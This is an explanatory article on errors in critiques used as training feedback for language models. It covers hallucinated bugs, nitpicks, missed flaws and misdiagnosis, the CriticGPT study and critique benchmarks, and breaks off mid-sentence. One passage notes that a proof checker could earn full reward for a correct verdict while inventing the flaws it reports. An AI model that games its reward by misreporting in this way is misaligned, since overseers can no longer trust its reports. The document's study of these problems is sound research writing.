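# Errors in natural-language critiques used as training feedback

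## What a critique is, how it can be wrong, and how it reaches a model's weights

In language model training, a critique is text that points out what is wrong with an answer and sometimes how to fix it. The critic that writes it may be a person but is often another language model. (This is different from the "critic" in reinforcement learning, which is a function that estimates future reward.) The older and simpler training signal is the scalar score, a single number, often 0 or 1, that rates an answer with no explanation. Developers now train on both. Critics make mistakes, such as reporting bugs that a program does not have, complaining about trivial faults, and missing important ones.

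### Imitation, scores and critiques

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities, and training changes the weights. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer.

Training by imitation starts from finished answers. At each position, the training program compares the policy's prediction with the next token in the answer and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. An answer of a thousand tokens gives a thousand small corrections. The drawback is that a person or a better model has to write the answers first.

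Reinforcement learning from a scalar score doesn't require answers written in advance. The policy writes several attempts at one question, and a unit test or a reward model (a second model trained to predict human ratings) scores each of them. The update makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each score with the average of its group. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version, every token of a passing attempt gets a push of +0.75 and every token of a failing one gets a push of −0.25, so the good lines of a failing program become less likely along with the bad ones. If all eight fail, every push is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) attributes this weakness to how little information the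 score carries.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that a policy-gradient method such as GRPO provides roughly one bit of information per attempt, while imitation provides an amount proportional to the number of tokens. At that rate, a run over 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each would deliver 320,000 bits, or about 40 kilobytes. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens before it receives a single number as its reward. That post starts from the puzzle that the method works so well anyway, so these figures are not a measure of how much a model can usefully learn.

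A critique gives more information than a score and takes less work to produce than a full worked answer. It can point to the faulty line, name the requirement that the answer breaks, or propose a change. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the critiques in their training runs with a bare statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. Their method did worse, so the content of the critiques helped. A 0-or-1 score has two possible errors, passing a wrong answer (a false accept) and failing a right one (a false reject). Because a critique contains more information, it can be wrong in more ways, and some of these errors do more damage than others.

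### The errors, on one short function

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers, or 0 if the list is empty. A model answers with this:

```python
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        total += numbers[i]
    return total / len(numbers)
```

The program correctly returns 4 for the list 2, 4, 6. Its one real fault is that it crashes on an empty list, because the last line divides by zero.

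A hallucinated flaw, or hallucinated bug when the answer is code, is a fault that a critique reports but the answer does not have. For example, a critic might write that `range(len(numbers))` runs one step past the end of the list and that the loop should use `range(len(numbers) - 1)`. The original loop was correct, because Python's `range` stops one short of the number in the brackets. The claim sounds plausible because off-by-one mistakes are common, but following the advice would break a working loop.

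A critic might instead object that the function should use Python's built-in `sum` rather than a loop. That is a nitpick, a complaint that is true or arguable but too small to matter. Nitpicks are not always easy to tell from real flaws. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system that writes and checks olympiad proofs, sorting the issues it finds into critical errors and gaps in justification. The paper notes that a minor gap may just be a concise argument.

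If the critique contains only the remark about `sum`, it also has a missed flaw, because it leaves out the empty list. A reader can test a claim about `range`, but can notice an omission only by finding the fault independently.

Misdiagnosis is a subtler failure, in which the critic reports a real problem but gives the wrong cause. For example, the critic rightly says that the function crashes on an empty list, but blames the loop for trying to read a first element that does not exist. The loop never runs on an empty list, and the crash comes from the division. A programmer who trusts the explanation will put a guard around the loop, and the function will still crash. Even critics that are given a correct solution often fail to locate the error. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) gave critics a wrong answer to a logic or maths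 problem together with a reference solution. The strongest critic, GPT-5.2, quoted a passage within five sentences of a true error in 57 to 67% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and a small model that reviewed its own work did so in about 20%. These figures are approximate because other models decided what counted as a true error.

Finally, a critique that identifies the error correctly but suggests a wrong fix also counts as misdiagnosis. For example, a critic might correctly report the division by zero but suggest dividing by `len(numbers) + 1`. The empty list would then give 0, as the task requires, but any list with a nonzero sum would give a wrong average.

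### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how often a critic errs. Precision is the share of its claims that are valid, and recall is the share of the real flaws that it reports. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) uses the two terms as an analogy in discussing CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find faults in code.

Suppose a longer program has four real flaws, and a critique makes six claims about it. Three claims describe real flaws, one is a nitpick and two are hallucinated. Recall is 3/4 because the critique misses one flaw. Precision is 3/6 if the nitpick counts as invalid and 4/6 if it counts as valid, so two honest evaluators can report 50% and 67% for the same critique. Raising either recall or precision tends to lower the other. If the critic adds six more claims, one identifying the fourth flaw and five hallucinated, recall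 rises to 4/4, but precision falls to 4/12 with the nitpick counted as invalid.

When an answer has no flaws, recall is undefined, and every flaw the critic claims to find is either a nitpick or a hallucination. A critic's precision therefore depends on both its skill and how many of the answers it reviews are flawless.

Whether a critique is valid also depends on the definition of "valid". *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses a demanding definition that requires each claim to come with a witness, such as a counterexample or a failing test, and a verifier to uphold the claim. The complaint about `range` fails under this definition because the loop doesn't overshoot on any list. Misdiagnosis is harder to classify. A strict count rejects the claim about the loop and the empty list, while a lenient one accepts it because the function does crash on an empty list. *AdvancedMathBench*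 (2026), a test of proof writing and proof checking, gives partial credit. It scores a model's review 1.0 for an exact match with the expert's diagnosis, 0.75 or 0.5 for looser matches, and 0 for the wrong verdict. A reviewer that correctly calls a proof wrong but gives poor reasons therefore still gets 0.5. The paper also uses these scores as the reward for training a verifier.

### Four routes from a critique to the weights

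When a model uses a critique only to revise one answer, a mistake in the critique harms only that answer, but training makes the effect last. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026), a survey of learning from language feedback, orders training methods from least to most compression of the language. The first methods keep the whole critique and condition the model on it. The next use feedback to decide which answers to keep as training text, followed by methods that reduce a judgment to a score for each step of the reasoning. The last methods reduce a comparison between two answers to one number. The survey focuses on how much useful information survives this compression, but the ordering also suggests how much of a critic's mistake can survive, and in what form.

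For example, suppose we repair the function by adding a first line that returns 0 for an empty list. The answer is now right, but the critic still reports its hallucinated bug, claiming that `range` runs past the end and suggesting `range(len(numbers) - 1)`.

The critique may go to a rater, human or model, whose label becomes a score. A rater who accepts the comment without checking it gives the function a lower score, which either serves directly as the reward or helps train a reward model. The score records a false reject but not the claim about `range` that caused it. The update then makes every token of a correct program slightly less likely, without favouring any particular replacement. The rater can stop the error by running the function on three numbers. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors who received a critic's comments as a draft of their own review often deleted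 some of them. A single error that gets past the rater may also have little effect among many sound ratings. A critic that makes the same false claim about every such loop is more dangerous, because more ratings do not average the error out. The same researchers warn that consistent biases in labels may degrade training.

The critique can also go back to the policy instead of to a rater, and the policy then uses it to write a revision. Song and colleagues update the policy as if it had written the revision in reply to the original question alone, since users will not supply a critique. Here the policy may follow the critique and write `range(len(numbers) - 1)`. The revised function drops the last number and returns 2 for the list 2, 4, 6. This is a harmful flip, a right answer turned into a wrong one. What the policy learns from the broken code depends on whether there is an outcome check,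 a test of the final answer that is independent of the critique. If the policy imitates only the revisions that pass, the broken function never enters the training data. Without a check, the policy imitates the bug. Song and colleagues prefer to compare the revision's reward with the average reward of the first attempts, so a failing revision after good first attempts becomes less likely. In most of their runs, they also ended the exchange as soon as an answer was right, so the repaired function would never have been critiqued. Tayal and colleagues see a further risk when developers keep the critique in the prompt during training, which is that the model may learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong.

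A developer can also train the policy to write the critique itself. In what Song and colleagues call feedback modelling, the policy receives a question and an answer and learns to predict the critic's text token by token, alongside its ordinary reinforcement learning. The hope is that training the policy to describe mistakes will also lead it to make fewer of them. With the hallucinated bug, however, the policy learns to reproduce the false sentence about `range` itself, and there is no revised program for a test to reject. The policy can then repeat the error if it goes on to review its own answers. To prevent this, the developer should check the critic's claims before training. Rewarding critiques for a correct verdict does not ensure that their claims are true. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which describes training a proof checker, explains that the checker can receive full reward for scoring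 a flawed proof correctly while inventing the flaws. Likewise, a critic that calls the unrepaired `average` wrong because of `range` has the right verdict but the wrong reason. DeepSeek addresses this with a second model, a meta-verifier, which checks that the reported issues exist and that they justify the score.

Finally, in self-distillation, a teacher reads the critique, and the policy learns to match the teacher's predictions at every token without seeing the critique. In the method of Hübotter and colleagues, the teacher is the policy itself, or a slowly changing copy, with the feedback added to its prompt. It doesn't write a new answer but computes its own probabilities at each position of the existing one. In their example, a function lists the numbers up to n, and the feedback says that n should not be included. The teacher's probabilities shift where the code sets the end of the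 range and hardly anywhere else. A false critique can cause an equally localized shift. It may raise the teacher's probability of `- 1` just after `len(numbers)`, and the policy then learns to match it, though no one has produced a revised program that could fail a test. Hübotter and colleagues took their text feedback mainly from running code, whose error messages report real events. *MulFeRL* (2026) ran a version of the method on critiques from the language model GPT-4o, which could include hallucinated bugs.

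Several things can block or limit the effect of a false critique on this last route. A judge model can check the critique's claims before the teacher sees them; *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses such a judge to diagnose its critic. If the model has learned the behavior of `range` well enough, the false claim may hardly change the teacher's predictions. The training rule can also limit the teacher's influence. Maniparambil and colleagues describe a variant called RLSD in which a verifier's score sets the direction of the update and the teacher adjusts only the size. RLSD's teacher reads a reference solution, but if it read a critique instead, the same rule would keep the hallucinated bug from turning a reward for the correct function into a penalty.

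A wrong score can discourage a good program, but a wrong critique can also contain an explicit instruction to write specific code, such as `range(len(numbers) - 1)`. Because the critique states its claim in words, a rater, a test or a judge may catch the error, whereas a mistaken score of 0 contains no claim to check. Theory does not yet settle which of these differences matters more, and Tayal and colleagues find no formal guarantees about when language feedback improves a policy. Whether and when a wrong critique does more harm than a wrong score is therefore a question for experiment and analysis.

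## Hallucinated bugs, nitpicks and missed bugs in human ratings of CriticGPT

In June 2024 OpenAI published a study in which paid programmers rated critiques of code and recorded the critics' mistakes. The critiques came from other programmers, ChatGPT, and CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues found that the models caught more bugs than the human critics did, but also reported more bugs that didn't exist.

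The error rates come from GPT-4-era models reviewing short pieces of Python, so they are weak evidence of how often a current critic errs. Maja Trębacz worked on CriticGPT, and *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as built for simpler tasks and unsuitable for deployment. The CriticGPT study is still worth examining in detail because it measured missed flaws and false ones on the same critiques, and because it openly acknowledged that it had not tested whether better critiques lead to a better policy.

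### Planting the bugs

Raters often can't tell whether a critique of ordinary model-written code has missed a bug. The critique may also make obscure claims that are hard to check, and many answers have no serious bugs. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert bugs, a step they call tampering.

Most of the code came from the stream of questions and answers that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The researchers kept answers that were at least half Python by line count and took the largest block of code from each. A contractor then edited the code to introduce a subtle bug. In the paper's illustration, a function that makes a list of n empty lists starts out like this:

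```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The contractor changes the last line:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

Both versions print the same thing, but the second makes n references to a single list, so appending an item to one appends it to all of them. The contractor also wrote a description of the bug, worded as if they had caught it in code review.

To keep the bugs hard, contractors ran a critic on the tampered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If it caught the bug every time, they were supposed to plant a trickier one, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. The researchers replaced the critic twice during the project, so some bugs were tested against ChatGPT and others against an early CriticGPT. To check that tampering left no obvious traces, they also trained classifiers to tell tampered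 code from untouched code, and small models struggled to do so.

For a more natural test, the researchers collected a second set of bugs from OpenAI's normal labelling work, where a rater had given ChatGPT's code a low score and pointed out a clear problem. These "human detected" bugs are real model errors, but they are easier for people to spot and less severe on average, as expected for bugs that a person had already found.

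Each set biases the comparison between people and models. A model had to miss each planted bug some of the time, which puts the models at a disadvantage, but CriticGPT was trained mostly on bugs of this kind, which helps it. The detected bugs exclude any that human raters missed. Both sets contain only code with a known bug, so neither can be used to measure how often a critic hallucinates bugs in correct code.

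### What the raters scored

A contractor saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them, along with the description of the known bug. For each critique they answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- whether it pointed out the known bug;
- whether it missed any clear and severe problem;
- whether it contained at least one nitpick;
- whether it contained at least one "fake problem", the form's name for a hallucinated bug;
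- how concise it was;
- how good it was overall, relative to the other three.

On most of these questions, a 4 meant "I'm unsure". The separate questions let the researchers distinguish a critique that finds a serious bug but adds a false claim from one that makes two small, accurate complaints, which would be hard to do from an overall grade alone.

Contractors agreed more about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about other attributes, such as nitpicks or comprehensiveness. This makes sense because they only had to compare the critique with a description of the bug on the screen. Agreement about which of two critiques was better was low for poorly rated ChatGPT code, which had no such description. It was significantly higher for tampered code, where the planted bug gave raters something definite to judge the critiques against.

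When the researchers trained critics only on comparisons of unmodified code, the critics did far worse on both planted and detected bugs in an automated evaluation, where GPT-4 stood in for the human raters. The researchers suspect that disagreement among raters had produced a worse reward model. This disagreement is also a reason to be a little cautious about the study's nitpick and hallucination rates, which rest on more subjective judgments than its counts of caught bugs.

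### How the ratings trained the critic

The researchers trained the critic with the recipe that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Contractors ranked several critiques of each piece of code. For tampered code, they ranked three model critiques and their own description of the bug. They tended to overrate their own description, but sometimes preferred a model's critique. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ranking, then used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to adjust the critic so that its critiques earned higher predicted ratings.

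This scheme did not penalise hallucinated bugs and nitpicks separately. Contractors were told to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks, and the reward model learned whatever weights they gave to those qualities. If contractors typically did not mark down a critique for one false claim when it also found the bug, the reward model would learn not to lower its score either.

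### Bugs caught, and the two 63 percents

ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did, and CriticGPT caught more than ChatGPT. The paper plots these rates instead of tabulating them. Raters also preferred the models' critiques to the human ones, and they preferred CriticGPT's more than 80% of the time.

The human reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI paid to help train ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about fifty minutes per critique. McAleese and colleagues read through their work to find out why the models had outperformed them, and settled on three causes, in order of importance: the reviewers wrote fewer comments, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular Python library, and some of the planted bugs were very hard to see. The researchers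 also think some people could surely beat these models, so the result is about the contractors OpenAI was using.

On naturally occurring bugs the lead is smaller, and here OpenAI's two accounts appear to conflict. In the abstract of the paper, raters prefer the model's critiques to human critiques in 63% of cases. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), they prefer CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases. Both are right. The paper's appendix lists the two comparisons separately, and they happen to round to the same number:

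| Comparison on human-detected bugs | Share preferring the one named first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against human | 62.8% | 60.5 to 65.1% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6 to 65.8% |
| Human with CriticGPT against human alone | 60.4% | 58.0 to 62.8% |

A 69% interval is narrower than the usual 95% one. At 95%, the first row's interval would be roughly 58 to 67%, still clearly above 50%.

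The last row is the basis for OpenAI's statement that people with CriticGPT's help outperform people without it 60% of the time. "Outperform" here means that another contractor preferred the critique written with CriticGPT's help. The 60% figure doesn't measure how often anyone labelled code correctly.

### False claims in good critiques

Human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than those from ChatGPT or CriticGPT. CriticGPT had substantially lower rates of both than ChatGPT, but the researchers call its absolute rate "still quite high". Raters still preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones, so they must have thought the extra coverage was worth the false alarms, at least on code they knew contained a bug.

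In one of the paper's samples, the task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path starts with the text `/safedir`. CriticGPT correctly identified that someone could get around this check by giving another directory a similar name, since a file in `/safedir_old` would pass. It also listed as a problem that the function opens files only for reading, which "ignores potential use-cases needing write or other file accesses", although the task didn't call for write access. According to the paper's caption, the critic found a real vulnerability but overstated the severity of the other issues.

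Another sample is a program that encrypts and decrypts text. One CriticGPT comment is that the name of an imported library could clash with that of an older, insecure one. Another is that the program discards the tag that would reveal tampering with the message. According to the caption, at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but it doesn't specify which. The program does discard the tag, so the comment about the library is more likely to be the hallucination. But a contractor without some knowledge of Python's encryption libraries would have a hard time deciding, and contractors often lacked that kind of knowledge.

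The comparison with human critiques should account for length. The form recorded whether a critique had at least one hallucinated bug, so a critique with more claims has more chances to include one. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being hallucinated, a critique with two claims has a 19% chance of containing at least one hallucination, one with four claims has a 34% chance, and one with seven has a 52% chance. Unassisted people made fewer comments, so their advantage may come partly from brevity, and the published rates can't separate that from better judgment.

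### Longer critiques and a cautious critic

Throughout the project, the researchers saw that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the bug but also more likely to contain something spurious. Models that hallucinated more often also caught more bugs. Recall rises because each further claim is another chance to name the real bug. If a critic makes its best-founded claims first, the ones it adds later will tend to be less certain, so precision falls.

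Reinforcement learning on its own moved CriticGPT toward shorter, safer critiques. On the human-detected bugs, this version had much higher precision than ChatGPT but could be less comprehensive. The paper doesn't spell out why training had this effect, but the reward offers a plausible reason. Imagine that the critic has already reported the planted bug and is considering one more claim, which has a 30% chance of being right. Say a correct extra claim would raise the predicted rating by 0.4 and a false one would lower it by 0.3. The expected change is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.09, so training favours leaving the claim out, even though three such claims in ten would have been real bugs. (The numbers are invented.)

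Caution only partly explains why CriticGPT had lower recall than the production version of ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues give a second cause, which is that the production model had received more training data and computing power. For a fairer comparison, they trained a version of ChatGPT on a scale closer to CriticGPT's, and CriticGPT had both higher precision and higher recall than that version on the detected bugs. Training on critiques therefore produced a better critic overall, and CriticGPT's recall was lower only in comparison with a more heavily trained model.

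The researchers also noticed that CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The critic will therefore tend to miss the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, and contractors who rely on it won't hear about them.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

To recover the lost coverage without retraining, the team made the critic write more and used the reward model to choose among the results, a method they named Force Sampling Beam Search. The procedure relies on the format of CriticGPT's critiques, in which each comment follows a quoted piece of code called a highlight.

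1. The program starts the critique with the marker that opens a highlight. The critic now has to quote some code and comment on it. The program samples four such continuations.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end-of-text token from each of these two, along with any final paragraph that quotes no code (a remark such as "these issues must be addressed"). It adds the opening marker again, which forces another comment, and samples four continuations of each critique, eight in all.
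4. It scores these eight, keeps two, extends them, and goes on in the same way until it has done four rounds. The rounds produce 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
5. From all 28, short and long, it picks the critique with the highest value of

   rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights,

   where rm_score is the reward model's score and num_highlights is the number of quoted passages.

Suppose candidate critique A has a score of 1.2 and two highlights, and candidate B has a score of 0.9 and four highlights. With a length modifier of 0.1, A totals 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 and B totals 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, so the program picks A. With a modifier of 0.2, A totals 1.6 and B totals 1.7, so it picks B. The choice changes at 0.15, because B scores 0.3 lower but has two more highlights. The modifier is in effect the amount of predicted quality a developer will give up for one more highlight.

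The researchers tried four values of the modifier, which gave the reinforcement-trained critic an average of two, three, four or five highlights. The "CriticGPT" in their main results is the version with four. The settings form a tradeoff curve between more comprehensive critiques and fewer spurious claims, and a developer can choose a point on it by changing the modifier. The same search also improved ChatGPT's critiques but covered less of the curve.

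The search procedure does not check whether a bug exists. If a program has one bug and the critic has already identified it, forcing another comment will produce a nitpick or a hallucination. The search rejects the longer critique only if the reward model lowers its score by more than the length bonus raises it. A false claim that usually convinces raters may well get a high score from a reward model trained on their rankings, and the search will then select it.

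### People editing the critic's draft

As the other remedy, the researchers filled in contractors' review forms with CriticGPT's critiques and let the contractors edit them. The contractors commonly deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often reworded them or added their own.

The teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They had fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than either model's critiques. At a given level of comprehensiveness, the teams made fewer spurious claims than the models did at any setting of the length modifier.

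But the teams also produced more nitpicks and hallucinations than people working alone. Contractors rarely added comments, so most of these probably came from the draft, and experienced programmers would have read false claims about code and left them in. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers also sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated bug, but gives no rate.

In an earlier OpenAI paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues looked for this effect in summaries of texts. They trained a critic to imitate human-written critiques, without reinforcement learning. People who saw eight of its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without help. When a writer had deliberately made a summary misleading, people with help found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without help. However, raters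 judged the critic's critiques helpful much less often than human ones.

Saunders and colleagues worried that people might be accepting critiques that only sounded right, so they asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge every critique. The writers considered 71% of critiques valid when people had assistance and 73% when they did not. This looks more reassuring than the CriticGPT result, though the two studies count errors differently. People produced an average of 0.96 valid critiques per summary with assistance and 0.62 without. These figures imply about 0.39 invalid critiques per summary with assistance and 0.23 without, so the number of false or worthless critiques rose by more than half while precision held steady. The CriticGPT raters recorded whether a review contained at least one false claim, and the share of reviews that did would tend to rise with such an increase.

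### Answers that a first rater had called flawless

The researchers also ran the reinforcement-trained critic, without the search, on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". Most of this data was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

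The 6% and 24% have different bases, so they do not show that critiques made people four times as good at finding hidden errors. The 6% is a share of all answers rated flawless, while the 24% is a share of only those the critic complained about. If the critic complained about half of the answers, the 24% would be 12% of the total. A critic that picked out the weaker answers would also raise the percentage, even if the text of its critiques had no effect on anyone.

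There was no answer key here either, and the contractors could see the critique when they formed their second opinion, so some of the downgrades may have come from contractors who believed a hallucinated flaw. In the other 76% of cases, the critic reported a problem but the contractor did not confirm a serious one. Those reports would include nitpicks, hallucinations, and true but minor complaints. The team found that starting with the answers whose critiques scored highest with the reward model raised the chance of catching a problem and lowered the rate of hallucinations, which suggests that the score was somewhat informative about whether a critique was true.

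Only one experiment directly measured whether critiques lead to more accurate labels. The researchers collected pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems, one that passed the official tests and one that failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to decide which was correct, without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not help them significantly. The test was harsh because, as the researchers point out, they had needed many samples from ChatGPT to find a correct solution to such hard problems, while each solution got a single critique from an early critic without the search.

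### From better critiques to a better policy

The results above concern the quality of critiques and labels, but the purpose of the work was to train better models. McAleese and colleagues assume that contractors who catch more bugs will produce data that trains a better policy. They did not train a policy on critique-assisted labels to test this.

As a result, the CriticGPT researchers don't know which balance of precision and recall a developer should choose. They write that an ideal experiment would repeat label collection and policy training for each balance, but this was too expensive. Their default of four highlights is therefore a choice about critiques, made without evidence of how it would affect the trained policy. Trębacz and colleagues later favoured precision for a reviewer whose comments go to working programmers. For automatic checks during training, they would rather catch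 as many errors as possible and tolerate false alarms. They don't compare policies trained at different settings, and they see a risk in their preference for training, because a model optimised too hard against an over-sensitive checker may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code.

The CriticGPT study also left open a related question, whether a critic brings consistent new biases into the labels. A critic that only reports faults will probably lower ratings. In the summary experiments of Saunders and colleagues, people rated model-written summaries 5.6 out of 7 on average without assistance and 4.9 with it. An equal drop for every answer is harmless, because training from comparisons depends only on which answer is rated higher. But if the critic is harder on some kinds of correct answer than on others, such as programs that use an unfamiliar library, the policy would learn to avoid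 them. McAleese and colleagues did not test for this. Researchers could do so by collecting labels for correct programs with and without critiques and looking for features that the downgraded programs share.

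## Other audits of critique accuracy, from benchmarks to code reviewers in use

Most answers that a critic reviews have no planted bug to check the critique against. To audit critiques of these answers, researchers have to decide what counts as one claim, find a judge for each claim, and work out what the critique should have mentioned. The benchmarks that established this approach are from 2024 and tested models that are now long outdated, so their methods matter more than their scores.

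### Splitting a critique into claims

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, describe a method called MetaCritique, in which GPT-4 does most of the work:

1. GPT-4 writes its own answer to the question and its own critique of the answer under review. These serve as references.
2. It splits the reference critique and the critique under audit into "atomic information units", the smallest statements that make sense by themselves.
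3. It judges whether each unit of the audited critique is true, with the reference answer at hand. The share of true units is the precision.
4. It checks whether the audited critique states or implies each unit of the reference critique. The share that it covers is the recall.

A critique of the averaging function from earlier, which crashes on an empty list, might read, "The loop runs one step past the end of the list, so the function raises an index error. It also crashes on an empty list, because the last line divides by zero." This critique has four units. The two about the loop are false and the two about the empty list are true, so precision is 2/4. If the reference critique contains the two true units and adds that the function should return 0 for an empty list, recall is 2/3.

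The critic made only one mistake here, but it produced two false units. Adding a true but useless remark, such as that the function uses a loop, would have raised precision to 3/5, and so would adding a true nitpick. MetaCritique's precision is the share of statements that are factual, which can be much higher than the share of complaints worth acting on.

Sun and colleagues tried the method on 100 flawed answers to questions that tested reasoning, reading and summarising. They left out tasks such as code generation, where finding the error takes special tools. Postgraduate students labelled the units, and GPT-4 agreed with their true-or-false labels 88 to 89% of the time, about as often as another student did on a sample. When GPT-4 judged model-written critiques without first writing a reference answer, its agreement fell to 81%.

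The method also matched human scores much better than asking GPT-4 to rate a critique from 1 to 7. On model-written critiques, its correlation with human scores was 0.89, compared with 0.39 for GPT-4's rating. The comparison slightly favors MetaCritique, because the students worked from the same GPT-4 references and list of units.

Sun and colleagues then scored several critics. Auto-J, UltraCM and SelFee are small open models trained to write critiques.

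| Critic | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 83.2% | 60.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.8% | 64.3% |
| Auto-J | 76.4% | 70.7% |
| UltraCM | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| SelFee | 69.6% | 51.1% |

As in the CriticGPT study, people made fewer false claims than the models but omitted more than most of the models did. The human critiques in the test set averaged 3.3 units, and the model-written critiques averaged 8.1.

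The judge's own mistakes distort these percentages. Suppose GPT-4 mislabels 12% of units and is equally likely to err on true and false ones. A critic with a real precision of 95% would then score 0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.12, or about 84%, and one with a real precision of 75% would score 69%. The gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 15. Under the same assumption, the human annotators' 83% would correspond to a real precision of about 94%.

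*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, from 2026, found that 73 to 81% of its critic's error flags were valid. That isn't obviously better than the 2024 figures, but the difference between them doesn't measure progress, because an error flag is a stronger claim than the average atomic unit.

### Which mistakes critics make

A precision score doesn't distinguish an invented bug from a wrong explanation of a real one. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICEVAL*, had human annotators sort the failures of critiques by type. Their benchmark covers nine tasks, including translation, chat, maths and code. For critiques of a single answer, the failures of GPT-4 and of human critics divided up like this:

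| Failure | GPT-4 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Misses some errors | 18.0% | 21.2% |
| Gives no suggestions for revision, or poor ones | 18.7% | 24.5% |
| Treats correct content as wrong (a hallucinated flaw) | 16.4% | 11.4% |
| Contains other errors | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| Correct but too complex | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| Wordy, repetitive or irrelevant | 14.9% | 12.1% |
| Other | 6.1% | 6.5% |

Each column of the table adds up to 100%, so 16.4% is the share of GPT-4's failures that were hallucinated flaws, not the share of its critiques that contained one. Lan and colleagues conclude that people make fewer outright mistakes than GPT-4. That agrees with OpenAI's ratings and may well be true, but these shares can't establish it without the total number of failures. If GPT-4 had 500 failures and the human critics had 800, the humans would have produced more hallucinated flaws, about 91 to GPT-4's 82.

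The table is better evidence about the mix of errors. For GPT-4, missed errors and missing or poor suggestions together account for more than a third of failures, over twice the share of hallucinated flaws. They were also the most common failures across all the models the benchmark tested. Such omissions can still mislead. In one example, a user asked for cool music from the 1920s, and a model recommended "In the Mood", which Glenn Miller recorded in 1939. The critic, Qwen-72B-Chat, did not point out that the song was from the wrong decade. It suggested adding more about the song, such as the fact that it was a hit for Miller's orchestra. Following this advice would make the answer longer without correcting the mistake.

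### Flagging wrong answers

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICBENCH*, asked an easier question, whether a critic can tell a wrong answer from a right one. They collected about 3,800 model-written answers to problems in maths, code, common sense and other kinds of reasoning, and 51.63% of the answers were wrong. Here precision is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the critic flags. The benchmark combines them in an F1 score:

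F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both numbers are high. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 86.0 out of 100 and GPT-3.5 scored 59.9, compared with 50.8 for random guessing.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. A critic that calls every answer wrong has a recall of 100% and a precision of 51.63%, which gives an F1 of 68.1. That is higher than the scores of GPT-3.5 (59.9) and of Auto-J (65.3) and UltraCM (61.1), the two models whose results Lin and colleagues take as proof that training on critiques works. These models may well have had some skill, but when about half the answers in a test are wrong, F1 does little to penalize a critic for calling correct answers wrong.

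A critic can also score low because it flags too few answers. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, flagged 22% of the answers when the prompt asked only for a verdict, but under 5% of the same answers when the prompt also asked for an analysis. A single F1 score combines how well a critic can tell right from wrong with how readily it flags answers.

### Precision falls as the policy improves

The share of wrong answers, on which a critic's precision partly depends, changes during training. Imagine a critic that flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Its results on 1,000 answers would be:

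| Wrong answers in the batch | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% |

In general, if w is the share of answers that are wrong, r the share of wrong answers that the critic flags, and f the share of right answers that it flags, then

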